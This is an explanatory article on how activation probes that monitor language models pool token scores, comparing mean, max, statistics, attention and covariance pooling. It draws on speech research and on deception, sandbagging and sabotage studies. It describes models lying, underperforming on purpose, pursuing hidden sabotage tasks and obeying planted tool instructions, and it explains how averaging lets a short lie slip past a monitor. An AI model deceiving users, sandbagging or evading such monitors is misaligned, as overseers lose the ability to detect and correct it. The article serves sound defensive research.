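# Pooling strategies for probes that detect misaligned model behaviour over whole responses

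## What a probe scores, and why token scores must be combined

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers and AI companies use probes as monitors that run alongside the model and flag activations resembling those from known bad cases, such as a model lying to its user or a user asking for help with a weapon. Probes need little extra compute because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a million times less compute than a separate language model reading the same text.

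A probe usually produces one score per token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), but monitoring requires a single score for the whole response. Pooling is the rule that combines the token scores into that single score. The choice of rule matters most when the bad behaviour takes up a small part of a long response, such as one false sentence in an otherwise honest report.

### From text to token scores

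A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the token's activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta that many probe researchers use, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. Language models mix information from earlier positions into each token's activation, so the activation of a word like "yes" can reflect the question before it.

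Many probes read a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues took layer 31 of 80, while Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, took one from the middle of the model. A linear probe then computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation. The vector w holds one learned weight for each number in x. The dot product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b shifts the whole scale. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the token score measures how far the activation lies along it. Training sets w and b and leaves the language model untouched.

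Researchers mostly find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and adjusts w and b to best fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means method computes w directly as μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the bad examples and μ⁻ is the average activation of the good examples.

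In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on a smaller Llama model. For deception, they borrowed a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They cut the last five words off each of 306 true statements and presented the rest as the reply of an assistant told either to be honest or to be deceptive. Words such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" are identical in both versions, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the versions share. With averaging as the pooling rule for both methods, logistic regression was better at separating high-stakes from low-stakes conversations (0.774 against 0.737 on AUROC, a measure explained below on which 1 is perfect). But the difference of means did better on one of the two deception tests, scoring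 0.992.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to include before pooling. Bajwa and Poesio scored only the assistant's words in the deception data, because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would reveal the label. In the high-stakes data they dropped the formatting tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends. Those tokens made up 53% of a training example, were the same in both classes, and diluted the pooled signal.

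### What the labels mean

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, so its score is only as meaningful as the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes, hallucinations (confident inventions) and falsehoods without any intent to deceive. They argue that the field lacks examples that clearly meet the definition. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding by reflex, and a model told to play a liar may simply be following instructions.

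One way around the problem is to leave intent out of the labels. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) labels "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. These labels are easier to assign, especially where the conversation itself contains the contradicting fact, but they leave out statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues expect this kind of workaround to help somewhat but to face much the same problem, since a labeller still has to establish what the model believes.

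Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test or task, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes as a model concealing its true capabilities. A deliberately wrong answer can match an honest wrong answer word for word, so labelling it requires knowing what the model can do. For sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues give an agent an ordinary task plus a hidden side task that the user never requested. A second language model judges each step. The first step that serves the side task and all steps after it count as positive, so some of the later positive steps may be harmless on their own.

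Harmful intent differs from misalignment because the user is the one with the bad intent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) gives each whole exchange between user and assistant one label for whether it contains harmful content. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies cases where the user has harmful intent as misuse, and reserves "misalignment" for an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Deception, sandbagging and sabotage by the model fall under misalignment.

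The distinction affects how far results carry over. Kramár and colleagues look for cyberattack requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, look for requests about biological weapons and read only the user's prompt. Such work is good evidence about how pooling works, such as what happens to a short signal in a long text. It is weaker evidence about where in a response a model's own deception would show up, because a lie, unlike a harmful request, may not be visible in the text.

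### When the order of pooling and scoring matters

Suppose a response has T tokens with activations x₁ to x_T. One can average the activations into a single vector and score that, or score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe the results are identical:

w·[(x₁ + … + x_T)/T] + b = [(w·x₁ + b) + … + (w·x_T + b)]/T

The dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products, and T copies of b average to b, so scoring the mean of the token vectors gives the same result as averaging the token scores. Descriptions that look different can therefore refer to the same probe. Cunningham and colleagues write their mean probe as a pooled vector, while McKenzie and colleagues write theirs as an average of token scores. Researchers can train on one vector per response, which saves a great deal of storage, and still inspect a score for every token afterwards. The equality also holds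 for unequal weights, provided they sum to one and are the same for the vectors and the scores.

With max pooling, scoring each token and then taking the maximum can give a different result from taking the maximum over activations and then scoring. For example, if two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and w = (1, 1) and b = 0, each token scores 3, so the highest token score is 3. Taking the maximum of each feature first gives the vector (3, 3), which scores 6 and corresponds to no token in the response. Papers use "max" for both methods. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score, while *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a formula that takes the maximum over activations before scoring.

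The sigmoid causes a subtler problem because it squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1, which flattens differences between high scores. Suppose one response has token scores of 6 and −2, and another has 1 and 1. Averaging the raw scores ranks the first response higher (2 versus 1), but averaging the sigmoid outputs ranks it lower (0.56 versus 0.73). Taking the maximum avoids this problem because the sigmoid doesn't change which token scores highest. McKenzie and colleagues apply the sigmoid after pooling. Papers differ even on how to apply the exponential moving average (EMA), a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight. Cunningham and colleagues smooth sigmoid outputs, while Kramár and colleagues, describing the same method, smooth raw scores.

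The order of averaging and scoring also matters for nonlinear probes. A common type, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes the activation through a small neural network whose units set negative values to zero. If a unit receives +1 at one token and −1 at another, averaging before this step gives 0, while averaging after it gives 0.5. Kramár and colleagues describe their MLP probe in the text as acting on a pooled or single-token vector, but their formula applies the network to every token and averages the outputs. With a linear probe, averaging the activations first would give the same score as averaging the outputs.

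### Pooling in training and pooling in use

A probe can use different pooling rules in training and deployment. The EMA probe of Cunningham and colleagues is trained with plain averages, then uses the highest value of the running average in deployment. Kramár and colleagues also try probes that use a softer weighted average during training and a hard maximum afterwards. Deployment requirements often lead developers to use different rules. For example, He and colleagues have labels only for complete exchanges but want a monitor that can react while the response is being generated.

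Training a probe with one pooling rule and scoring with another is risky, because the training places few constraints on the scores the second rule uses. For example, the training loss of a mean-pooled linear probe depends only on the average token score in each response. It does not directly penalise a high score on one harmless word, which a maximum would then pick out. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a direct test of a mismatch. Directions fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when the score was the maximum over all tokens, with a loss of up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. The experiment did not include directions fitted across all tokens, so it is evidence against the mismatch but does not show how well a maximum would work with a probe trained for it.

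### Measuring a monitor

A monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score of a response exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of bad responses that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good responses that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The most common summary, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that a random bad response scores above a random good one, with ties counting half:

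AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Random guessing scores 0.5. The score does not depend on how common bad cases are, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of faulty tool calls, uses it to compare models with different error rates. But how common bad cases are still matters to an operator. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 43% of bad responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million responses, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 43 true ones.

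McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes on conversations labelled by their stakes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, their best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor found 55%. They conclude that the probe could serve as a first filter backed by a stronger monitor, but not as a standalone alarm.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad responses at a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor scores 5% of good responses above every bad response and the other 95% below every bad response, its AUROC is 0.95. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold falls among those top-scoring good responses, so the monitor catches nothing. If another monitor scores 90% of bad responses above every good one and the other 10% land at random among the good, its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches about 90% of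 bad responses at the same false-alarm rate.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor built on mean activations that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% at the same setting. High AUROC did not ensure detection partly because Gao computed AUROC over single attempts but counted false alarms per task, with ten attempts at each task. If a harmless attempt sets off the alarm 5% of the time and attempts are independent, a harmless task sets it off about 40% of the time, so a 5% limit per task requires a much stricter threshold. Gao had required at least 40 bad cases in advance, so treats the result as insufficiently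 supported.

Thresholds are also hard to set. In the same experiment, thresholds chosen for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test data. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 for a 1% limit.

Many studies therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 1%. Cunningham and colleagues consider a single point too noisy and use log-space AUROC instead. This is the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 10%. False-alarm rates below 1% take up half of this axis, compared with one hundredth of the axis in ordinary AUROC. Scores on the two measures are not comparable. If log-space AUROC is scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1, guessing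 gets about 0.02.

He and colleagues report all three measures, and their results show that AUROC has little room to rise when it is already near 100%. Changing how the probe pools its evidence during training raised AUROC from 97.4% to roughly 98.2%, while improving detection at 1% false alarms by 35.55% and log-space AUROC by 16.8%.

### Two toy responses

Two invented responses let the reader check pooling rules by hand. Each has 200 tokens, and each token's score is the raw value of w·x + b.

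Response A contains a lie. Ten consecutive tokens in the middle score +4 each, and the other 190 score −1 each.

Response B is innocent. One alarming keyword partway through scores +5, and the other 199 tokens score −1 each.

Response B resembles real cases. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". Their probe classified it as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". A paper by He and colleagues describes the same failure in harmless biology discussions, which share much of their vocabulary with requests for help with a weapon.

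A useful monitor has to rank A above B. Which pooling rules do that, and which put the innocent keyword on top?

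## What speech research found about mean, statistics and attention pooling

Speech researchers faced the pooling problem before anyone used probes to monitor language models. Voice recordings can last from a few seconds to several minutes, but a speaker-recognition system must represent each one as a single fixed-size vector. In 2018 a Japanese team compared four pooling rules in otherwise identical systems. The best-performing rule keeps both the average and the spread of the features, and at least one recent language-model probe uses a closely related rule.

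### The speaker verification task

*Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Bai and Zhang, 2020), a survey of the field, treats pooling as one of the main design choices, alongside the inputs, the network structure and the training objective. The experiments below concern speaker verification, the task of deciding whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. The system scores how similar the new recording is to an earlier one by that person and accepts the claim if the score passes a threshold.

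Software first cuts the recording into short slices of sound called frames. In *Attentive Statistics Pooling for Deep Speaker Embedding*, Okabe, Koshinaka and Shinoda (2018) took one frame every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds of speech gave about 3,000 frames. Each frame started as 20 or 40 numbers describing its mix of frequencies. A five-layer neural network then combined each frame with its neighbours, 15 frames in all, and produced a vector of 1,500 numbers for each frame. These vectors correspond to a language model's activations at each token.

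A pooling layer merged the frame vectors into one, and a further layer reduced the result to a speaker embedding of 512 numbers. The researchers trained the network to identify the speaker of each recording. They then dropped the identification step and compared embeddings, so the system also worked for people not in the training data.

The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER). Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of accepting impostors equals the rate of rejecting genuine speakers. For a monitor, an EER of 4.7% means a detection rate of 95.3% at a 4.7% false-alarm rate. Like AUROC, the EER gives little information about how a system performs at much stricter thresholds.

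### Four pooling rules

Call the frame vectors h₁ to h_T. Mean pooling computes

μ = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T

Statistics pooling joins this to the standard deviation of each feature over the recording:

σ = √[(h₁² + … + h_T²)/T − μ²]

Statistics pooling computes a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, so 1,500 features give a pooled vector of 3,000 numbers. A linear probe on this vector would need twice as many weights as a mean-pooled probe. For a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, the probe would have 16,385 parameters instead of 8,193, counting the bias in both cases.

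The standard deviation measures how much a feature varies over the recording. Two people may speak at the same average pitch but have different standard deviations because one speaks in a monotone and the other's pitch swings widely. Okabe and colleagues also wanted the standard deviation because it captures variation across the whole recording, whereas recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, can in practice link only frames no more than about a second apart.

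The attentive versions replace equal weights with learned ones. A small network gives each frame an importance score,

e_t = v·f(W h_t + b) + k

where f is a simple nonlinear function and v, W, b and k are learned. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

α_t = exp(e_t) / [exp(e₁) + … + exp(e_T)]

Attentive mean pooling uses these weights in the average, and attentive statistics pooling uses the same weights for both parts:

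μ̃ = α₁h₁ + … + α_T h_T

σ̃ = √[α₁h₁² + … + α_T h_T² − μ̃²]

Both formulas reduce to the ordinary versions when α_t = 1/T for every frame. The network learns the importance scores from the speaker labels alone, so nobody has to label which frames matter.

### How the four rules compared

Okabe and colleagues ran all four rules on two datasets. The first was telephone conversations from the 2012 speaker recognition evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, with test recordings of 30 to 300 seconds. The second was VoxCeleb, which contains speech from online videos and has test recordings averaging about 8 seconds. For VoxCeleb, they trained on 140,286 segments from 1,206 speakers and tested on 40 other speakers. They also compared the rules with the i-vector, a summary of a voice from a statistical model, which had been the standard method for the previous decade.

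Equal error rates in percent (lower is better):

| Pooling rule | NIST 2012, all lengths | 30 s | 100 s | 300 s | VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.57 | 3.58 | 2.07 | 1.86 | 4.70 |
| Attentive mean | 1.99 | 3.00 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 4.52 |
| Statistics | 1.58 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 4.19 |
| Attentive statistics | 1.47 | 2.46 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 3.85 |
| i-vector (older method) | 1.50 | 2.66 | 1.09 | 0.58 | 5.39 |

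On both datasets, adding the standard deviation to mean pooling helped more than adding attention. The standard deviation cut the error by 39% on the telephone data and 11% on VoxCeleb, while attention cut it by 23% and 4%. Okabe and colleagues call the telephone result surprising because an earlier group had introduced statistics pooling without reporting whether the standard deviation improved accuracy. Adding attention to statistics pooling cut the error by only a further 7% or 8%. At 30 and 300 seconds, statistics and attentive statistics pooling differ by only 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to draw much of a conclusion from.

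The standard deviation helped more on longer recordings, lowering the error of mean pooling by 30% at 30 seconds and by 56% at 300 seconds. With mean pooling alone, the error fell only from 2.07% to 1.86% between 100 and 300 seconds. The older i-vector method still beat all four pooling rules on the longest recordings.

Attention looks less helpful at strict thresholds. Okabe and colleagues also report a detection cost that assumes only one identity claim in 1,000 is genuine. As usually normalised, this cost is the miss rate plus 999 times the false-acceptance rate, so a system that rejects everyone scores 1. The scores on VoxCeleb lie between 0.51 and 0.60, which implies a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.06%. On that dataset, adding attention alone to mean pooling raised the cost from 0.550 to 0.598, while adding the standard deviation alone lowered it to 0.530 and adding both lowered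 it to 0.513. On the telephone data, adding attention alone lowered the cost from 0.484 to 0.399. VoxCeleb has only 40 test speakers, so the reversal could be noise, but it is a reason not to infer performance at low false-alarm rates from the EER.

### What the attention weights learn

*Attention Mechanism in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Okabe and colleagues, 2018) compared a speaker network's attention weights with the output of a separate speech detector on one recording. The correlation was 0.37, so the weights reflected more than whether a frame contained speech as opposed to coughs or silence.

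They then tested whether the weights would still be useful outside the network that produced them. They trained one network with ordinary statistics pooling and another with attentive statistics pooling, then swapped parts between them. The training data were in English, but the test speakers spoke Cantonese or Tagalog, and all the error rates were much higher than in the 2012 evaluation.

The ordinary network had an EER of 11.47% and the attentive one 11.10%. Applying the attentive network's weights to the ordinary network's frame vectors gave 11.06%, slightly better than the attentive network. The weights also improved the i-vector method, which shares no parts with either network. The paper reports that reduction in error as 6.6% in its results and 9.0% in its abstract. So a frame's importance seems to depend partly on the recording and not only on the particular network.

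In the reverse swap, Wang and colleagues pooled the attentive network's frame vectors with equal weights, and the error rose to 18.06%. The frame vectors had adapted to the pooling rule used in training. A network trained with attention can produce misleading vectors for frames that get almost no weight without much effect on its output, which may explain why equal weights did so badly.

### Several sets of weights, and weights for each feature

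One later extension of attention pooling, multi-head attention, learns several sets of weights instead of one, pools the frames once with each set and joins the results. Safari, India and Hernando (2020) say in *Self-Attention Encoding and Pooling for Speaker Recognition* that this is meant to capture different kinds of information. For instance, one set could give most weight to vowels and another to pauses.

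Vector attention gives frame t a separate weight α_{t,c} for each feature c, instead of a single weight α_t. Each feature's weights sum to one over the recording. One feature can then draw mostly on the start of a recording while another draws on the end. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) use this form together with weighted standard deviations in *Universal Pooling Method of Multi-layer Features from Pretrained Models for Speaker Verification*. They took it from ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker recognition network.

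Vector attention and the standard deviation both make it harder for a developer monitoring a model to trace an alarm to particular words. With one weight per token, the pooled vector's score equals the weighted average of the token scores, so the developer can see how much each token contributed. Vector attention breaks this equality because it gives each feature of a token its own weight. The standard deviation also breaks it, because each token's contribution depends on the mean of all the others.

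Safari and colleagues instead simplified the pooling layer. It has a single learned vector, the query, and does not compute a standard deviation. Each frame's importance score is the dot product of the query with the frame vector. Attention probes for language models use the same formula. The system reached an EER of 5.44% on VoxCeleb, compared with 7.87% for the x-vector, a standard network with statistics pooling, and it had about a quarter as many parameters. Safari and colleagues also replaced the network before the pooling layer and changed the training loss, so this comparison does not show that a query is better than a standard deviation. With an ordinary loss, the same system had an EER of 6.32%. Details outside the pooling layer can matter even more. On a smaller training set, a more elaborate way of comparing embeddings reduced the x-vector's error from 12.62% to 7.83%.

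### Why a lie is not like a voice

A speaker's identity leaves traces in nearly every frame, so more frames give a better estimate of the voice. In the 2012 data, error rates fall steadily from 30 to 300 seconds under every pooling rule. Safari and colleagues could even train on three-second chunks and test on whole recordings. A lie, however, may take up only a few tokens. A longer response around it adds tokens that carry no sign of the lie, and averaging over them dilutes the signal and makes the lie harder to detect.

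The standard deviation is less sensitive to this problem than the mean, at least in a simple case. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens score higher than the rest by an amount Δ, and all other differences are zero. The mean rises by pΔ, while the standard deviation is

Δ√[p(1 − p)]

When p is small, the standard deviation is roughly Δ√p. Making a response 100 times longer without lengthening the lie divides the rise in the mean by 100, but the standard deviation by only about 10.

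In the toy responses, the dishonest Response A has a mean of −0.75 and an average squared score of (10 × 16 + 190 × 1)/200 = 1.75, so its standard deviation is √(1.75 − 0.5625), about 1.09. The innocent Response B has a mean of −0.97 and a standard deviation of √(1.12 − 0.9409), about 0.42. The means differ by 0.22 and the standard deviations by 0.67. The keyword in Response B would have to score about +14.5 for its standard deviation to match Response A's.

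This advantage has limits. A standard deviation has no sign, so ten tokens at −6 would produce exactly the same spread as ten at +4, which is one reason to keep the mean alongside it. The spread also still depends on response length. If the same ten-token lie sat in a 2,000-token response, the spread would drop to 0.35, below that of the innocent keyword in its 200-token response.

Real token scores also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to lying. If random variation with a standard deviation of 2 is added to every token score, the expected spreads become about 2.28 for A and 2.04 for B. The gap between the spreads shrinks to 0.23, hardly more than the gap between the means. A response that mixes code, prose and tables could easily have a wider spread than a dishonest paragraph.

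The other major difference is training. The speech researchers trained the frame vectors and the pooling rule together, so the network could learn to put information about the speaker into the spread of its features. A probe reads a fixed model that learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. Nothing in that training required the spread of the model's activations over a response to carry information about honesty. The jump from 11.10% to 18.06% when Wang and colleagues removed the attention weights shows how strongly a speech network can rely on joint training. They also successfully transferred the weights to another network, which is more encouraging for probes, but that network had also been trained on speaker recognition.

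Large pretrained speech models offer a closer parallel because they learn from unlabelled audio. Kim and colleagues tested three of them, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, without any further training. They averaged each layer's output over the frames and compared pairs of recordings by the angle between their averages. The best layers differed between models, and outside one clean studio dataset only wav2vec 2.0 gained much from its pretraining. They infer that speaker information is spread over several layers, so their own system trains an additional network on all layers before applying attentive statistics pooling. The test used only the mean, so it does not show whether a standard deviation would have recovered more from the same features.

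### From standard deviations to covariance

Statistics pooling has another weakness for probes. The calculation for the toy responses used the spread of the token scores, w·x, but statistics pooling records the spread of each feature separately. The spread of the scores cannot be calculated from these alone, because it also depends on which features rise and fall together.

Consider two responses of two tokens each, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. The first has activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In both, each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so statistics pooling returns the same vector. But the token scores are 2 and −2 in the first response and 0 and 0 in the second. The pooled summary has to include the covariance of the two features, which measures how they vary together, to distinguish the responses. The variance of the token scores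 is w·Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the features.

Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) introduced a practical version of this idea. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, designed the method for models of DNA. The motivating example is a protein that binds to a strand of RNA only if a certain sequence sits exactly on a loop in the strand. Suppose one feature of the model marks the sequence and another marks a loop. Both are high at the same position in a strand that binds, but at different positions in a strand that doesn't. Each feature's average is the same in both strands, but the product of the two features, averaged over positions, is positive in the strand that binds and about zero in the other.

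For a sequence of T activations with D numbers each, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the average of all such products is

C = XᵀX/T

Strictly speaking this is the second moment and not the covariance, because the formula does not subtract the mean. Goodfire found that subtracting it brought no improvement. The full matrix is too large to use directly: with 8,192 numbers per activation it has 67 million entries. The method therefore shrinks each activation to k numbers first, using two learned matrices L and R:

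M = (XL)ᵀ(XR)/T

A linear layer then computes one score from the k × k entries of M. The probe has 2Dk + k² + 1 parameters. With D = 4,096 and k = 64, that is 528,385, compared with 4,097 for a mean-pooled linear probe and 8,193 for an attention probe with one query. Developers can also train L and R to reconstruct C, which requires no labels, and then fit only the small final layer on labelled examples.

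Rewriting the formula shows what such a probe does with individual tokens. If W holds the weights of the final layer, the score of the response is

(1/T) × [s(x₁) + … + s(x_T)] + b, where s(x) = (Lᵀx)·W(Rᵀx)

Covariance pooling in this form gives each token a score that depends on products of its features, then averages the scores. This is mean pooling with a richer token score. It can detect combinations of features that a linear probe misses, and a developer can still trace an alarm to particular tokens. But every token counts equally, so averaging still dilutes a short signal.

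The toy responses illustrate this if s is the square of the old token score. The dishonest response then averages 1.75 and the response with the innocent keyword averages 1.12, so the dishonest one correctly ranks higher. Lengthening the dishonest response to 2,000 tokens lowers its average to 1.075, which ranks it below the other.

### Tests of covariance probes

Goodfire tested covariance pooling on DNA. In predicting 39 kinds of measurement along the genome, it improved R², the share of variation explained, by 52.9% over mean pooling. On 763 labels for the biological roles of genes, it raised AUC by 8.4%. Goodfire describes these as small-scale checks of the approach. It also says that mean pooling guards against overfitting when labelled examples are scarce. Many deception datasets are as small as the one Bajwa and Poesio built from 306 statements, and a probe with half a million parameters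 could easily fit accidental features of so few examples.

Researchers have since applied the method to language models. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate whether a model's forecasts of real-world events would turn out to be correct. They compared mean, attention and covariance pooling at all 36 layers and at seven points in the model's reasoning, and tested the probes on ten forecasts for each of 302 questions. Attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were overconfident.

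The selected covariance probe had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the confidence the model stated in words. The probe was better calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts were correct. The average gap between the two was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two other news sources, with gaps of 0.064 against 0.089 on one and 0.140 against 0.178 on the other.

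No pooling rule was consistently best on two further models, both from Zhipu AI. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had the best AUROC, at 0.790, while a mean-pooled probe reached 0.768. For GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues selected an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783, though a linear probe had the best calibration. In a separate test on mathematics, the probes they selected used only the last token before the answer, without pooling.

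Forecasting also resembles speaker recognition more than lying. Probes that read the forecasting model at the end of the prompt, before it had reasoned, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so the signal was there from the start and did not depend on a few decisive tokens. The paper calls one probe, which uses attention pooling, a "lie detector", but its labels mark wrong forecasts, not lies. The experiment tested whether the probe's output shifted when removing a news article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning.

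Hollinsworth and colleagues did test a covariance probe on falsehoods and sabotage. They adapted it from unpublished Goodfire code, and it is closer to statistics pooling than the original because it includes the mean. At each token, the probe joins the activations of six layers and reduces them to 64 numbers in two separate ways. It averages the first set over the tokens. For the second set it computes a true covariance matrix C, with the mean subtracted, and then a matrix square root:

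S = [0.9 C + 0.1 (tr C/64) I + δI]^{1/2}

Here I is the identity matrix, tr C is the sum of the variances and δ is a tiny constant. The square root puts the variances on the scale of standard deviations. The other terms keep the calculation stable when there are few tokens, because a 64 × 64 covariance matrix from 20 tokens has at most 19 independent directions. The probe then extracts 256 features from S, each of the form a·Sb with learned vectors a and b, and a linear classifier combines them with the 64 averages. For Qwen3.5-397B, the Alibaba model on which Hollinsworth and colleagues tuned their probes, this probe has about 3.2 million parameters. Six single-layer linear probes together have about 25,000, and a small transformer they trained on the same tokens and layers has 7.3 million.

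On held-out examples from the dataset of falsehoods, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and the transformer probe 0.998. Using only the last token, linear probes averaged 0.925 across layers and small neural networks averaged 0.956. The linear probes would probably have done better with a higher learning rate, because their loss on held-out examples kept falling up to the highest rate tried.

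Results on sabotage varied by model. The table gives the percentage of sabotage steps that each probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks with hidden side tasks. Kimi K3 is from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Nemotron models are from Nvidia.

| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 16.4 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
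| Neural network, last token | 30.5 | 39.2 | 23.2 |
| Transformer, several tokens | 61.2 | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Covariance and mean, several tokens | 64.5 | 29.1 | 3.2 |

The covariance probe had the highest detection rate of the four on five of the nine models, including Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model. However, the simple linear probes caught 50% more sabotage steps than it did on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and it was almost useless on the small Nemotron-3 Nano. The covariance may not be the reason it did well on the other models. The transformer probe doesn't compute covariance and came within a few points of it on Kimi K3, which suggests that reading several tokens and layers together may have mattered more. Isolating the effect of the covariance would require comparison with a probe that uses only the mean over the same tokens, and none of the four does this.

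The sabotage tests also provide little evidence about long responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question about the agent's conduct and a one-word answer to what the agent had written, and computed the mean and covariance over only those tokens, perhaps twenty in all. Neither this study nor the forecasting work tests the simpler method from speech research, which takes the mean and standard deviation of each feature, on deception by a language model. Nor does either measure how covariance pooling performs when a ten-token lie appears in a response of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

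## Averaging over the whole response

The simplest way to pool token scores is to average them. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) used this method to test whether a probe trained on short factual statements could detect Llama-3.3-70B deceiving people in more realistic situations. At least five later studies rebuilt or reused the probe, so its strengths and faults are unusually well documented.

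### How the probe works

Apollo used the training design that Bajwa and Poesio later borrowed, in which the same unfinished statement appears as the reply of a model told to be honest and of a model told to be dishonest. The researchers insert the replies instead of having the model generate them, and record the activations as the model reads them. In an example from *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the reply stops at "The blue whale is the", before it is either true or false. The probe cannot learn to check facts from such fragments, so it can only learn to detect whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

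Each token takes the label of its instruction, with y = 1 for dishonest and y = 0 for honest. A logistic regression then treats every token as a separate training example. With N tokens in all, it chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log σ(w·x + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·x + b))] + λ‖w‖²

where the last term penalises large weights. A token counts fully even if it carries no trace of the instruction, so training favours a direction along which most tokens of a dishonest reply score somewhat higher. It gives little credit for a very high score on one or two tokens. That suits a probe whose scores will be averaged.

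The probe scores a new response by averaging the scores of the tokens the assistant wrote. Finally, to set a threshold, Apollo ran the probe on replies from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests unrelated to deception, and aimed for a value that 1% of those replies would exceed.

The tests covered three kinds of deception. In Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In the insider trading test, a trading assistant under pressure to make a profit trades on inside information and then either lies about it or confesses. In the sandbagging test, the model follows an instruction to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. Apollo reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for distinguishing deceptive responses from honest ones, including 0.964 on Roleplaying. At the 1% threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, including 96% on Roleplaying.

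Apollo Research also found that the probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, and on at least one honest response for no apparent reason. In other cases the token scores looked reasonable but their mean misclassified the response. The probe also scored ordinary chat much lower than text about deception, so the researchers suspected that it partly detects the topic. If so, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary chat responses will wrongly flag a larger share of honest responses about lying, fraud or secrecy.

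### Setting the threshold on ordinary chat

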